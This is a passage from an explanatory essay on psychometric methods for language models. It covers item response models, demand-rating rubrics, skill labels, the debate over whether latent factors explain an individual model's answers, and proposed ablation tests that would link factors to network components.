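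P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ − d₁) · σ(a₂θ₂ − d₂)

The table applies both equations to four invented models. In the second equation, each requirement has a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5.

| Reading, arithmetic | P(correct) if abilities compensate | P(correct) if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0, 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 4, −2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

If a question requires both abilities, a researcher can also estimate which one probably failed when the model answers incorrectly. The first model has a 0.82 probability of meeting the reading requirement and a 0.38 probability of meeting the arithmetic requirement. When it gets the question wrong, there is a 90% chance that it failed at arithmetic and a 26% chance that it failed at reading (it may fail at both). But this calculation assumes that the two abilities correspond to separate steps inside the model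 and that the steps fail independently, and test scores alone don't establish either assumption.

Researchers need models that are strong in some abilities and weak in others, such as the last one in the table, to tell which equation suits a question. Such models are uncommon because the general factor is strong. When all abilities rise together, adjusting the weights and difficulties will often make either equation fit.

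Cognitive diagnostic models treat each skill as either present or absent, and use a table listing the skills each question requires. In one common version, test-takers with all the required skills answer correctly except for occasional slips, and those missing one or more answer correctly only by guessing. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers have not yet applied most of these more advanced methods to AI.

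Researchers fit ordinary item response models by estimating the abilities, weights and difficulties together from many language models' right and wrong answers. They therefore have no weights for a question that no language model has answered, and adding new models may change all the estimates.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by rating each question from its text. They wrote 18 rubrics, with levels from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, since these can make a question harder without requiring more of any one capability. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be rated 4 for modelling other minds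 and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They also give each question a separate number for how hard its answer is to guess.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the selected questions right. Adding many copies of the level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

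Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a possible explanation for a single failure. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), Zhou and colleagues would predict that the model fails because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. The model's surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for this, as in the equation where every skill is required.

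Their most successful predictions came from random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, rather than from these ability profiles. They trained one for each language model to predict success directly from a question's 19 ratings. They compared these with a fine-tuned Llama model that read the question and with a random forest that used embeddings, lists of numbers representing the question's words. The table gives AUROCs (guessing scores 0.5) averaged over the 15 language models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

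| Source of the test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama and better than the embeddings. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, they did better than both. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the real success rates, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks versus 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, however, their AUROC advantage on new benchmarks almost disappeared (0.710 versus 0.704). Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to having too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

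Good predictions do not show that a model has 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success almost as well as all of them. They also say that unusualness, length and ease of guessing account for an important part of the predictability. The classifier might correctly predict that a model will fail because the question is long, even if the rubric ratings suggest that logical reasoning was the cause.

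Zhou and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. The preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, and slightly lower AUROCs on new tasks. The 88% may therefore be an AUROC that Microsoft described as accuracy.

Other researchers have reused or revised the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of benchmarks that cost less to run. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates the levels against estimates of the share of the world's population that could answer each question. Each extra level divides that share by the same number. This gives the levels a clearer meaning, but a question that few people can answer may still be easy for a language model, and one that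 most people can answer may be hard for it.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that the questions are mostly text and include too little long-term planning, tool use and image interpretation. The profiles also describe a language model by itself, while employers often use agents that add memory and tools. If an agent fails at a task, the cause may therefore lie outside the model.

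### Labelling the skills in each question

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) label questions with named skills instead of levels. They had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of which include images, and name the skill it used at each step. It gave each skill several names, from broad ones such as "visual recognition" to narrow ones such as "treble clef recognition". They then grouped the questions by skill across the benchmarks, which produced 278 groups of at least 100 questions.

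The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels by mixing them with irrelevant ones and showing the mixture to three other models, which judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant. People who checked a smaller sample judged 95.7% relevant. The labels were about as reliable on questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but grouping the questions by skill showed larger differences. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on questions that involved computing molar mass and 19% less accurate on those that involved applying constitutional law. Moayeri and colleagues then sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in the other questions. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% overall, and by 3.5–6.8% on MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark. For all three models,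 accuracy by skill on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.79 or higher with accuracy by skill on the benchmarks with images.

The labels therefore help predict where a model will succeed. They are weaker evidence of why it failed on a particular question, because each question has an average of about 15 labels (about 690,000 labels across 46,000 questions). A single mistake in unit conversion would also count against the groups for molar mass, chemistry and anything else the question involved.

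The labels also describe GPT-4o's written solution, and another model may use a different method. GPT-4o might well label 36 + 59 with "carrying", but researchers who traced that sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku found no carrying. If Haiku got such a sum wrong, anyone relying on the label would attribute the failure to a step Haiku doesn't use.

### The objection from differences between models

Psychologists have a more basic objection to explaining one person's answer by a factor. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) presents it for human test-takers, but most of it also applies to language models.

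Their argument starts from how researchers infer an ordinary factor, which is from differences between test-takers. Each test-taker has one fixed position on the factor. Since a cause has to vary together with its effect, that position can't cause the differences among a single test-taker's answers. For example, if a language model gets one question right and the next one wrong, its position on the factor was the same both times.

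The claim that a model would have done worse with less of an ability may only compare it with a weaker model. Borsboom and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that Einstein would have failed an intelligence test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly. They argue that this claim merely compares people with fruit flies and gives no information about how Einstein solved the problems.

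A factor model can fit a population without fitting the individuals in it. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which one person's scores varied over time along one factor, another's along two, and so on. One or two factors still fitted the differences between these people at a single moment very well, even if most of the people had a different structure.

Two test-takers can have the same position on a factor and fail the same question for different reasons. One may forget part of a pattern, and the other may be unable to imagine it rotated. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a factor can explain why some people score higher than others, but that it doesn't describe the process behind anyone's answer. As an example, they list the steps Einstein takes to solve a number puzzle that begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and general intelligence is not among them. He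 reads the puzzle, tries several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13.

Weinberger later objected that nothing can cause differences between people without also acting within them. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that Weinberger's argument shows what strong assumptions a causal interpretation of these models requires. Even if Weinberger is right, researchers would still have to identify the cause in each language model, and it may differ between them.

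The objection applies only partly to the demand profiles, because Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers alone. The demands vary between questions, so they can help explain why a model passes one and fails another. A researcher could test such an explanation by rewriting a failed question to lower one demand without changing the others. If the model then succeeded, that demand contributed to its original failure. But two models could respond to the change in the same way and still use different methods.

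### Repeated measurements of one model

Borsboom and colleagues recommend measuring the same person many times and looking for factors in how that person's scores vary. This is difficult with people because they remember earlier questions, and psychologists can't erase those memories between attempts. A language model can start each attempt from the same state.

Researchers can use a language model's repeated attempts at a question to test an assumption that Borsboom and colleagues call untestable in people. Suppose an item response model gives language models with the relevant abilities a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly. This could mean that each of those models answers correctly on 70% of its attempts, or that 70% of them always answer correctly and the rest never do. Running each model 100 times on the question would distinguish the two cases.

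Repeated attempts alone can't reveal a factor within one model. If every answer is a separate random sample, success on one question is unrelated to success on another, so there are no correlations to analyse. Correlations appear only if something, such as the prompt, changes the results on many questions at once. A researcher could write 200 prompts and use each with the same 500 questions. If the algebra questions improved together under some prompts and the reading questions under others, the model's performance would vary along at least two dimensions. A prompt can't add knowledge to the network's parameters, so differences between prompts might reveal changes in which capabilities the model uses.

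Copies of a model saved at different points in training would also provide correlated scores. But most scores rise as training continues, so the leading factor might reflect the amount of training, much as the general factor partly reflects model size. In the Pythia models, some attention heads also took over the function of others during training while performance stayed steady, so copies with the same factor score could rely on different components.

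These methods would show whether a factor describes variation within a model as well as between models. They would not solve the rotation problem or identify the process behind any one answer. If a prompt improved a model's answers to all the algebra questions, the model might have switched to a better method, made fewer mistakes with the same method, or understood the required format.

### Low use and low success when used

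Item response models usually work from right and wrong answers, which don't separate the use rate u from success when used q. Researchers can separate the two with an extra assumption. Suppose that a model applies its capability to the same share of questions at every level of difficulty, and never succeeds without it. Then

P(correct) = u·σ(a·θ − d)

On very easy questions, σ is close to 1, so accuracy levels off at u. If the model gets 80% of the easiest questions right and 40% of the harder ones, its use rate is 0.8, and when it uses the capability on the harder ones, its success rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Some item response models include such an upper limit to allow for inattention.

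The assumption fails when use depends on difficulty. Model A from the earlier example uses its full procedure on all the easy sums and none of the harder ones. Its accuracy on easy sums would suggest a use rate of 1, so a researcher would blame all its failures on the procedure. The researcher would conclude the same about Model B.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, come closer to measuring use by adding propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. More of an ability should never lower a model's chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In their example, a model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference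 and still choose correctly. They describe this pattern with two logistic curves:

P(correct) = A·σ(a(θ − l))·σ(a(h − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and h are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The number a controls how sharply the probability of success falls outside that range, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the range.

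The researchers studied colour preference, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer without knowing. They made their questions easy so that failures would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and could measure how far each propensity moved. Propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either alone.

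This is evidence that behavioural tendencies affect scores separately from ability. But a model's preference for red doesn't show how often it uses its capability for addition. To measure that, researchers would need a record of whether the capability ran on each attempt. The next table shows 100 attempts at addition by a hypothetical model.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Used its addition procedure | 30 | 10 |
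| Did not use it | 6 | 54 |

These four numbers give u = 40/100 = 0.4 and q = 30/40 = 0.75. The model's success rate when it doesn't use the procedure, g, is 6/60 = 0.1. An ordinary item response model would have only the totals of 36 right and 64 wrong. To record whether the model used the procedure, one could check for an intermediate result that only this procedure produces, or measure how much the relevant circuit influenced the answer, as de Varda and colleagues did for the digit circuit.

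Errors in the record could also produce a misleading answer. If the detector recognised only successful uses, it would miss the ten failures in the first row. The estimates would then be u = 0.3 and q = 1, so a procedure that fails a quarter of the time would look perfectly reliable but seldom used. Researchers therefore need to test a detector on cases where they know the procedure ran and gave a wrong answer. They would also have to make the procedure run on the other 60 attempts to find out whether it would have worked.

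### Factors and the components of a network

Researchers could connect the two kinds of account by checking whether a factor corresponds to particular parts of a network. None of the studies of factors, demand ratings or skill labels described above did this, although Kearns proposed something similar for future work.

Circuit studies provide mixed, indirect evidence about whether a factor has a counterpart in the network. In GPT-2 medium, choosing the right name and choosing the right colour shared most of their important attention heads, though the two tasks would probably have different skill labels. Addition in digits and addition in words would probably have the same label, but their circuits had few neurons in common. Neither result answers the question, because the researchers didn't estimate factor loadings for those tasks.

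Researchers could directly test whether a factor found from many models' scores corresponds to components inside one model. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 on an arithmetic factor. The researchers could find components shared by the model's circuits for the first two tests, ablate them, and measure all three scores again. If the factor corresponds to those components, the first two scores should fall much further than the third. The researchers would need to choose the components using different questions from the ones they score, and compare the results with ablating general-purpose components of similar importance. A small drop would not rule out a connection, because backup components could hide the effect.

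The same experiment would work with demand ratings. If ablating some neurons lowered a model's quantitative ability from level 4 to level 2 and left its other abilities unchanged, those neurons would be a plausible part of what the rating measures. The result would apply only to that model, since another model with the same profile might use different components. To explain a particular wrong answer, researchers would still have to check whether those neurons contributed to it.
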